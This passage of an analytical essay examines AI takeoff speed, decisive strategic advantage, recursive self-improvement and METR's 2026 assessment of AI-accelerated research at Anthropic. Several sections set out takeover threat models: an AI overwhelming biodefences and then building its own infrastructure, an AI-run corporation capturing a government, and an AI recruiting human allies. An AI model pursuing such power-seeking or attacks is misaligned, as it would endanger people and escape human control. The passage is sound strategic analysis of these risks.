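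Whether progress looks smooth also depends on the curve one expects it to follow. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one expects hyperbolic growth.

Two of the trends, chess ratings and image recognition errors, concerned AI, and neither jumped by ten years' worth of progress. This is weaker reassurance than it sounds, because AI improves so fast that a ten-year jump would be enormous. At the old rate of 6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would be 60 points, and the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 was 36. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies it by more than 100,000. If a single release went from one-minute tasks to tasks that take a full working year, it would fall just short of AI Impacts' lower threshold. Measured the same way, the arrival of reasoning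 models, which put the index about 5 points above its old trend, was a jump of about nine months.

Two historical patterns fit recent AI rather well. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures (4.6 per trend against 0.7). AI progress likewise seems to jump more often on single benchmarks than on broad indices. Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Reasoning models also brought a jump and faster growth together. Grace calls this link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden advance is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

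A plateau in AI progress may not be safe either. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that chips, energy and talent can keep accumulating while AI research is stuck. Whoever then finds a better method can apply all of those resources to it at once. If developers had invented language models when compute was 100 times cheaper, he argued, the models would have improved much faster, leaving less time to legislate. Governments would also be likely to relax during the plateau and to distrust the people who had warned them. Broad measures of AI progress have shown no such plateau since he wrote.

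### Smooth growth at three speeds

Even perfectly smooth progress can leave little time to respond, as with the first nuclear reactor. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2023 model by Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy that includes no sudden breakthrough. Davidson still expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, and to become far better than people within another year.

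The time horizon is a simpler example. Five doublings multiply it by 32, which takes a system from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill most of a working week. The three doubling times above give very different dates for that. Suppose a government needs 18 months to agree on a rule and begin enforcing it.

| Doubling time | Time for five doublings | Growth in the horizon over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
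| 7 months | 35 months | about 6 times |
| 4 months | 20 months | about 23 times |
| 89 days | about 15 months | about 71 times |

All three curves are equally smooth, and each is a straight line on a logarithmic chart. But the last leaves less than half as much time to respond as the first. At the fastest rate, the rule would come into force when systems could handle tasks about 71 times as long as those its drafters had in mind. Part of the acceleration may come from AI's contribution to research. If so, there is no reason for the doubling time to stop falling at 89 days.

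### Thresholds

Steady growth in one quantity can also produce a real jump in another. Grace gives the example of crossing the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly far enough until 1919, after 16 years of getting faster, and the first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped even though the range and speed of aeroplanes had both improved step by step.

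The intercontinental missile is an even clearer case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at several thousand miles an hour to reach another continent, and the first one was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace notes that somebody watching the separate trends could have predicted this. Predicting a similar jump in AI would require knowing in advance which skill is limiting and how much of it a dangerous task needs.

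Long tasks have a threshold of this sort built in. Toby Ord, a philosopher, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an AI agent may be about equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If so, an agent with a 50% horizon of h hours completes a task of T hours with probability

0.5^(T/h)

Suppose an intrusion into a computer network would take a skilled person 40 hours. An agent with a five-hour horizon succeeds about 0.4% of the time. The success rate rises to 6% at a ten-hour horizon, 25% at 20 hours, and 50% at 40 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, this rise takes one year.

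If an evaluator gave the first agent 20 attempts, there would be a 92% chance that all of them failed. If the evaluator repeated the trial four months later with the agent available then, there would be a 72% chance of at least one success. After the full year, the agent would break in on half its attempts. This change affects what safety tests on weaker models can reveal.

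## When a technological lead becomes decisive

Nick Bostrom argues that a typical technological lead of a few months to a few years matters little if takeoff lasts decades but could be decisive if it lasts days. Most gradualists expect takeoff to last months or years, about as long as the lead itself, which makes it harder to tell whether the lead would be decisive.

Bostrom's account also includes a "crossover", which *Superintelligence 6* describes as the point after which most inputs to further improvement come from the AI itself. Katja Grace points out that before the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which must then be improving about as fast as the leader. So a project could pull away much more easily after the crossover than before. But *Superintelligence 6* objects that Bostrom's argument gives little sense of how much the effort going into AI would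 grow or where the crossover lies. Without such numbers, it is hard to distinguish AI from other technologies where effort also grew and nobody took over the world.

### Kokotajlo's 30-year lead

Kokotajlo (2019) had heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, he assumed that this was right and argued that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project or a single AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

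Kokotajlo first applies Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players, to war. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. Germany in 1939 was perhaps 400 points above Poland. Kokotajlo guesses that it was also about 400 points above the entire world of 1910, if the whole country had arrived in that year with its tanks and aircraft. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, some state could have taken over the world of 30 years earlier.

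His best evidence is from naval history. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete, since one new ship could defeat a combined fleet of the old type. Similarly, in a dogfight between planes built 30 years apart, only ammunition would limit how many old planes the newer ones could shoot down.

Kokotajlo admits that he is no historian, and winning a battle is easier than occupying a planet. Being first also hardly mattered for many technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but didn't change the balance of power, and which every developed country now has. Nobody was ever 30 years ahead in electricity, so the example doesn't quite contradict Kokotajlo, but it does suggest that such long leads are rare. He agrees that no country achieved one.

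The second step is to scale the lead down. If progress runs ten times faster, 30 years' worth of change takes three years, and if it runs 100 times faster, the same change takes 0.3 years (a little under four months). A lead of 0.3 to 3 years might therefore be decisive.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep one, because speeding up research 10 to 100 times would not by itself make secrets leak that much faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Britain, however, was trying to protect a whole economy's secrets for decades, while an AI company would have to protect only its own for a few years.

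Kokotajlo then describes how this might happen. The leading companies "go quiet", funded by investors or governments, and the best of them starts a year ahead. Partway through, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at Christiano's 10 to 100 times the speed, they are equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. The lead reaches the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times faster than during the Industrial Revolution, which is in the upper part of Christiano's range.

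### The mistake about hoarded ideas

A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious problem and withdrew the argument.

The problem was in a simple model he had used to answer the common objection that no project could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, several projects discover ideas, and each can either publish an idea, which makes it available to everybody, or hoard it. A project can use all the public ideas plus its own hoard, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it finds new ones. The project with the biggest hoard therefore makes the fastest progress, and its lead in ideas grows even though the rest of the world together is discovering far more.

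This is correct so far, but Kokotajlo's case for a decisive advantage depended on the lead in clock time, meaning how long a follower needs to reach where the leader is now. He had treated the two kinds of lead as the same.

He explained the difference with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one entering three seconds before the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car is always three seconds behind. Likewise, if no project shares anything, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in clock time stays the same.

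Real projects publish or leak many of their ideas. Suppose the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public sources, which speed up its rival equally. The leader's advantage in ideas grows slightly, but the time its rival would need to reach the leader's current position shrinks dramatically.

A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and the leader is 300 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. Progress then speeds up tenfold everywhere. The leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 of them public and 100 its own, while the follower gains the same 900 and finds 80 more itself. After a year, the leader is 320 ideas ahead, but the follower can now gain that many in 320/980 of a year, or just under four months, instead of the three years it originally needed to catch up.

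To keep a three-year lead at the new pace, the leader would have to be almost 3,000 ideas ahead. Kokotajlo concluded that, other things being equal, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

One reader asked whether the power to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas, and Kokotajlo said that maybe it should. The original argument still fails in that case. At 100 ideas a year, the 30-year lead he thought decisive amounts to 3,000 ideas, and so does the three-year lead he thought decisive at 1,000 ideas a year. Faster progress shortens the time lead needed but doesn't change the number of ideas. The leads that are common today are worth only 300 ideas in this example, so the leader would have to build up the rest during the takeoff.

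Kokotajlo gave up only the claim that a lead would probably last. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years during a soft takeoff would probably be decisive, and that companies often start with leads of that size. He also thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive advantage. He gave no calculation for the 30%, but in his model a larger share would help, because the company would rely less on outside research that also helps its rivals.

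Another reader argued that technology might speed up while leaks and spying, which depend on people, did not. Hoarding technology would then be easier than in earlier accelerations. Kokotajlo agreed and predicted that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in the Industrial Revolution, but he did not know whether the effect was large enough to offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

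### Companies need customers and states can tax

Christiano objected instead that the model left out trade. A company that wants to stay ahead needs chips, energy and much else from the rest of the economy. If its technology is very valuable, it can get far more of these by selling the technology than by hoarding it, so companies that trade should get ahead of those that keep everything in-house. Christiano also doubted that AI progress comes mainly from rare, clever people talking to each other. He thought computing power, energy, data and ordinary software mattered more, and these are harder to hoard than an insight.

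Kokotajlo partly accepted this. In an economy growing as fast as Christiano expected, the investors who could afford a leading project one year would be far poorer than those funding research the next. A secretive project funded by the earlier investors would fall behind even while it had the world's largest store of ideas.

There are two plausible ways around the problem. First, a company can sell what its technology does without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Most frontier developers now do something similar by selling access to models while keeping the weights private, although distillation gives followers part of the benefit. Second, a government can tax the whole AI economy and spend the proceeds on a project that keeps all its discoveries secret. The project would have public ideas as well as its own, and its budget would grow with the AI economy.

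Christiano conceded something close to this. He agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy" for a major world power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war handily, and that this would take less and less time if progress accelerated. He found it implausible that a smaller entity, such as a corporation, would do the same. The concession matters because the reassuring argument takes most of its evidence from companies overtaking each other. Five American companies could stay close to one another while the United States, or China, moved decisively ahead of every other country.

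Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He was picturing a corporation that took over the American government through "some skullduggery" and lobbying and activism much improved by AI, rather than war. Its own AI systems would probably have taken over the corporation first. The commenters on Katja Grace's notes argued about the standard historical example, the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Cortés and Pizarro each began with a few hundred men, but they also brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, took leaders hostage, and gained great numbers of local rebels as allies. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between human factions. I think the example supports both sides, because superior technology did not conquer Mexico by itself, but the small number of invaders at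 the start would have been a very poor guide to the result.

A country that expects its rival's lead to become decisive may also start a war before that happens. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, with both sides expecting superintelligence to be as decisive as a nuclear monopoly. China might then consider attacking American data centers.

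### What a constant lag does to the capability ratio

The capability ratio is how many times more capable the leader is than the follower on some stated measure. At any moment, it depends on both how many months ahead the leader is and the shape of the growth curve.

Suppose both projects grow exponentially at rate g and the follower is T behind. The leader's capability at time t is C₀e^(gt), the follower's is C₀e^(g(t−T)), and the ratio between them is

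e^(gT)

This expression does not contain t, so the ratio never changes. If capability doubles every four months, for example, a leader six months ahead is about 2.8 times as capable as the follower today and will be 2.8 times as capable in five years. The absolute difference between them also doubles every four months, so a chart on a linear scale can make the leader seem to be pulling away even though the ratio is constant.

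The formula also supports Kokotajlo's scaling in one respect. Growth of 3% a year for 30 years and growth of 30% a year for three years both give a ratio of e^0.9, or about 2.5, so if a 30-year lead was decisive at the slower pace, a three-year lead should be decisive at the faster one. Still, an economy 2.5 times the size of another doesn't sound able to conquer the world. If a 30-year lead was ever as decisive as he thinks, the reason must be the advantage of new weapons over old ones, which a ratio of total output doesn't capture.

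The picture changes if growth feeds on itself so strongly that the growth rate rises in proportion to capability. Capability then follows the curve k/s, where s is the time remaining until the formula gives an infinite answer. A follower on the same curve, T behind, has s + T remaining, so the ratio is

(k/s) ÷ (k/(s + T)) = 1 + T/s

| Time the leader has remaining | Ratio with a three-month lag | Ratio with a six-month lag |
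|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 months | 2 | 3 |
| 1 month | 4 | 7 |

In this example, the follower stays three months behind the leader, as it has been for years. Yet within eleven months, it goes from being nearly as good as the leader to a quarter as good. An outside observer would have had good reason to call the race close.

Chips, electricity and the time that experiments take will eventually limit growth. Suppose the leader reaches that limit one month before its curve would have gone to infinity, when it is four times as capable as a follower three months behind. The follower keeps improving, and the ratio falls to three after a month, two after another month and one after the third. Including the two months before the leader reached the limit, the leader would be at least twice as capable for four months. Whether that is long enough for a decisive advantage depends on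 what the leader can do in that time.

Both formulas assume that the follower travels the same curve as the leader, only later. Copying can shorten the follower's lag, and a shortage of chips can lengthen it. The ratio also depends on the measure used, since a system with four times the time horizon of its rival is not necessarily four times as good at anything else. Whether AI progress follows the self-accelerating curve depends mostly on how much AI systems contribute to AI research.

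### A small edge in the right place

In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Kaj Sotala thinks the usual question of whether an AI could become vastly better than people at everything is too narrow. For a decisive advantage, an AI only needs to be better at some form of attack than humanity is at defending against it. A fast takeoff would automatically make it so, but a modest improvement in one crucial field might too.

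He gives biological warfare as an example. An AI that could overwhelm human biodefences and was moderately good at logistics and production might kill enough people to break up human society, then use factories it had legally bought to build its own infrastructure. It would not need to be a genius at politics or physics.

He argues in part that attack may be easier than defence. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers usually benefit from new technology first because they move faster and don't have to obey laws or sit through committees. Defenders also have to succeed every time. If they have a 99% chance of stopping each attack, they have only about a 37% chance of stopping all of 100 independent attacks. But Schneier observes that society has mostly won so far, because the attackers could not do enough damage.

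Sotala adds that an AI relying on power stations run by people can't destroy those people and keep running. So it needs the means to rebuild as well as to attack, unless it expects people to shut it down anyway and decides to take the risk. One of his readers, Vadim Kosoy, replied that this protection weakens over time, because the more people automate their infrastructure, the less an AI will need them to run it.

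The capability an AI needs for a decisive advantage also depends on its aims, and is lower for a system with worse aims. An AI that cares about people alive today would have to find a way to take power without killing many of them, which may require much more skill than if it only wanted to calculate digits of pi and had no such constraint.

This is a serious problem for step 4 of the reassuring argument, that rivals who stay close to the leader prevent a decisive advantage. A leader 10% better across the board may be the first to cross a threshold in one kind of attack. But Sotala compares the AI with humanity's defences, which in a close race would include AI systems almost as good as the attacker. In the comments on Grace's notes, Christiano wrote that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with today's unprepared world, but that he would be surprised if the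 world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. Nearly equal rivals help only if they have started using their models for defence in time. Some defences are also slow to deploy. After a pathogen attack, for example, making and distributing a vaccine would take much longer than working out how to respond.

### Products, habits and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater capability turns into power so readily. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish capability from power and argue that the word "superintelligence" has confused people by conflating them (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep control of advanced AI, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it.

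Their reason is that a new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes anything. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides about the essay, Narayanan distinguishes four stages, each with its own speed limit. Researchers invent a method (such as language models), companies build products around it (such as an AI code editor), individuals start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt.

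Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025). They report that hardly anyone was using OpenAI's "thinking" models nearly a year after their release, until GPT-5 began choosing the right model automatically. Institutions can be far slower than individuals to adopt new technology. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor say that even self-improving AI would not get around such limits, because the limits are outside the AI.

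We can use the lead formula to put their claim in numbers. Suppose capability doubles every four months, but the power anyone gets from it doubles only every two years because factories, customers and regulators hold it back. A six-month lead then makes the leader about 2.8 times as capable but only about 1.2 times as powerful. Slow adoption reduces how much power each month of lead adds, but it doesn't shorten the lead, since the follower has to wait for the same customers and regulators.

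Their critics doubt that the slowness will last. *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual early effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish mentions that the profit motive and the arms race between the United States and China could push adoption past the usual obstacles.

I put more weight on a different objection, which is that the speed limits apply to uses that need other people's cooperation. A hospital has to trust a diagnostic system before using it, but an attacker doesn't need permission from the owner of a computer network, and an AI developer doesn't have to wait for the public before using a new model in its own research. So Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to think that a company can't quickly come to dominate the world by selling AI, but much weaker ones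 to think that nobody could seize power by force or stealth. They would answer that societies can harden themselves against such attacks and that people can control AI without solving the problem of its aims. They think controlling AI in this way is not particularly hard.

### RAND's model of leaders and followers

An economic advantage might also build up slowly, without any attack, until it was too large to reverse. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models this possibility with two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can replace human workers completely. The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it.

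When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has faded, two equations govern the gap in quality, x, and the gap in deployment, z:

change in x per year = λₓx + βz

change in z per year = ρx + λ_z z

A negative λₓ means that the quality gap tends to close by itself as knowledge spreads. At −0.14, for example, the gap would halve in about five years. A positive λₓ means that the gap tends to widen by itself, because better AI helps its owner build still better AI. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

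A positive λₓ makes the gap grow in this version of the model. But the gap can also grow when both λs are negative, provided that

βρ > λₓλ_z

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, both λs are −0.2, so each gap on its own would close fairly quickly, while β and ρ are both 0.9. The leader still pulls away, because the product of β and ρ (0.81) is far larger than the product of the λs (0.04). It uses its AI more, learns more from that use, and then has better AI to deploy. In practice the leader soon runs short of chips, which slows this loop. A second loop can then take over, in which the richer bloc buys more hardware, runs more AI and becomes richer still.

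Sytsma ran the full model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges and head starts of three, six, 12 or 24 months. About 21% of the runs settled back towards equality. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires its economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs, about 28%, also counted as diverging, but the leader in them was on average only 30% richer after 20 years.

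In this model, the length of the head start mattered less than the conditions in which it occurred. When investment responded quickly, 46% of runs reached the 100-fold gap after a three-month head start, compared with 62% after a 24-month one. The share of runs that returned to equality hardly changed.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities, and Sytsma himself presents the results as a map of possibilities. He drew λₓ evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, which made AI progress self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs. About 78% of those runs ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest, so they accounted for 96% of all such gaps. Anybody who thinks self-reinforcing progress is unlikely should therefore expect 100-fold gaps far less often than the headline figure of one half.

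The model also leaves out wars, alliances and misaligned AI, and it assumes that the follower doesn't try harder to catch up as the gap widens. Sytsma says that if the follower did, the gap would become very large but stay finite, instead of growing forever. He also says explicitly that being 100 times richer is not the same as being able to coerce anyone. Even with self-reinforcing progress, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which is slow by Bostrom's standards, so the follower would see it growing.

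A follower that sees a decisive lead coming may not be able to do much about it. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower restricts the leader's chip access and slows the leader's research once the leader is five times richer. The strongest version prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where AI progress did not speed up further AI progress, though there were only about 80 such cases. When progress did speed itself up, the same policy prevented the gap in about 12% of cases and delayed it by little more than a year in the others.

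## Whether AI-assisted research widens the leader's advantage

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. A model that writes code and runs experiments speeds up research, which produces a better model, which speeds up research further. In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop more capable successors with little human help, and those successors then do the same. If growth feeds on itself strongly enough, a follower can stay three months behind and still end up with a small fraction of the leader's capability. The argument that slow, smooth progress rules out a decisive advantage therefore holds only if this loop is weak or speeds up everybody about equally.

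### When the loop accelerates and when it fades

In a July 2026 note on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss whether the feedback could be strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining. Much of the debate is about the size of a quantity called r.

Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from a fixed amount of computing, so it doubles when the same result needs half the computation. Cumulative research effort is all the work that researchers have put in so far. The number r is how many times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles:

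efficiency ∝ (cumulative effort)^r

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. When their efficiency doubles, they do twice as much research each month. But improvements also get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next few go like this:

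| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.5 months | 17 months |

When r is below 1, the loop slows down. Efficiency still improves much faster than it would with a constant number of human researchers, in which case each doubling at r = 0.7 would take 2.7 times as long as the last. When r is above 1, the loop accelerates, and at r = 2 the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 20 months. Efficiency can't actually become infinite, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process.

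New chips complicate this because they let a company run more AI researchers even without better software. If a company's computing power doubled every year, a loop with r = 0.7 would settle at a steady pace of a little over two doublings of efficiency a year instead of fading. So a company's progress can speed up a good deal even if software improvements alone could never lead to a takeoff.

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and values above 1 for some other software. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden modelled the whole loop for Forethought in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They put r at about 1.2 when AI takes over all AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed it would fall as software approaches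 its limits. They estimated a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The range for r is too wide to show whether the loop accelerates at all, and the estimates come from human research, which AI research may not resemble.

### How far computing power limits research

The calculation above assumes that more researchers always means proportionally more research. But researchers also need experiments, and experiments need chips. Suppose a project spends a share w of its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

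1 / ((1 − w)/s + w)

If experiments take up half of a research project's time, a tenfold speed-up in everything else makes the project only 1.8 times as fast, and no amount of extra intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. If experiments take up a tenth of the time, the same tenfold speed-up makes the project about five times as fast.

People who expect a strong feedback loop reply that w is not fixed. Better researchers choose more informative experiments, catch bugs before wasting a run on them, and learn more from small models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. Sceptics answer that some methods can only be shown to work at full scale, and full scale keeps growing. Epoch AI found that OpenAI spent most of its research computing on work other than final training runs. This shows how much experimentation a leading company now wants, but not how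 much of it better thinking could replace.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to try to measure how easily researchers can substitute for computing power. They could do so easily in one version of the model, but hardly at all in the other, which counts how many experiments near the frontier a company can run. Because these companies hired people and bought chips at the same time, their history provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied without an increase in chips.

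OpenAI says computing power could become a more important constraint on its research as other bottlenecks shrink, according to a summary in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI says this coincided with both wider use of its coding agents and more available compute, so the record is weak evidence that the agents alone caused the increase.

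### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the loop inside a real company comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and records of spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 key staff.

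Using Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

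The estimated acceleration of 1.9 times depends partly on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent ones, called Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. An earlier estimate, in the system card (the safety report published with a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5, left out the newest models and was 1.7 times. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone looking only at released models could still have argued that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace.

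METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If that figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase over Anthropic's old pace. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace, so that help makes it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This leaves out some of AI's total contribution, because Anthropic's staff were already using models before October 2025.

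People still run the research, and staff told METR that AI speeds it up mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. So the doubling, if it is real, came before AI could do all the research itself. METR had already criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking this possibility in its review of the company's February risk report (METR 2026).

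METR gives several reasons why the estimate may be too high, in a text republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Some of Anthropic's progress may have had causes other than AI. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. And Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like acceleration. The estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes understated practical effects.

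METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

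Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and state which of them relied on the missing material. It acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement far more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to fit the evidence together. The growth in index scores is therefore the best-supported public finding, while the 80% attributed to AI depends much more on METR's judgement.

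### What staff and companies report about themselves

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said that the most capable internal model made them on average around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity.

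Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the overall speed-up would be 1.8 by the formula above. The choice of half is arbitrary, so the closeness to METR's estimate is a coincidence, but the example shows how a huge gain for individuals can become a modest one for the company.

There are also good reasons to doubt the individual gains. METR's review in May criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a similar result, asking how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. In a 2025 METR trial, AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower, but they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models are far better now, but people may be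 no better at judging their own speed. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026, they reported that the tools had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and METR's *Featured Research* warns that even this may be too high.

Anthropic's official figures have been much lower than those from its polls. In its August risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR read both the public risk report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,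 research group says*.

The figures "less than twice", 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 shouldn't be read as a rising series, because they don't all use the same baseline. The August figure compares Anthropic with what it would be without AI help, while METR's compares it with Anthropic a year or more earlier. The company's pace could have doubled since then partly for reasons other than AI.

OpenAI's September account mostly measures how much its researchers use AI. OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. The research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight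 hours of human work, whereas in June the agents' total effort was still less than the humans'.

That is very fast growth in the amount of work agents do, but agents can work for days on something useless. OpenAI also found that they rarely did high-level planning. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubted that the acceleration was visible in results, and he read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. He was right to ask for results instead of usage figures. However, METR's later report counts against a general claim that nothing has sped up, at least at Anthropic.

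In mid-November, OpenAI formally rated GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to contribute to AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers both Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached the High level for AI self-improvement and Sol did not.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical model could create unprecedented new ones. For self-improvement, High means roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Critical requires something close to full automation, such as a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The High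 rating therefore fits METR's picture of AI as a strong assistant, but it does not measure how much faster OpenAI is moving.

### Whether the leader gains more than its rivals

METR studied one company, and a lead depends on at least two. Suppose a leader starts four months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and then speeds up to 1.9 times that pace for a year. What happens to its lead depends on the follower:

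| Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of old-pace progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
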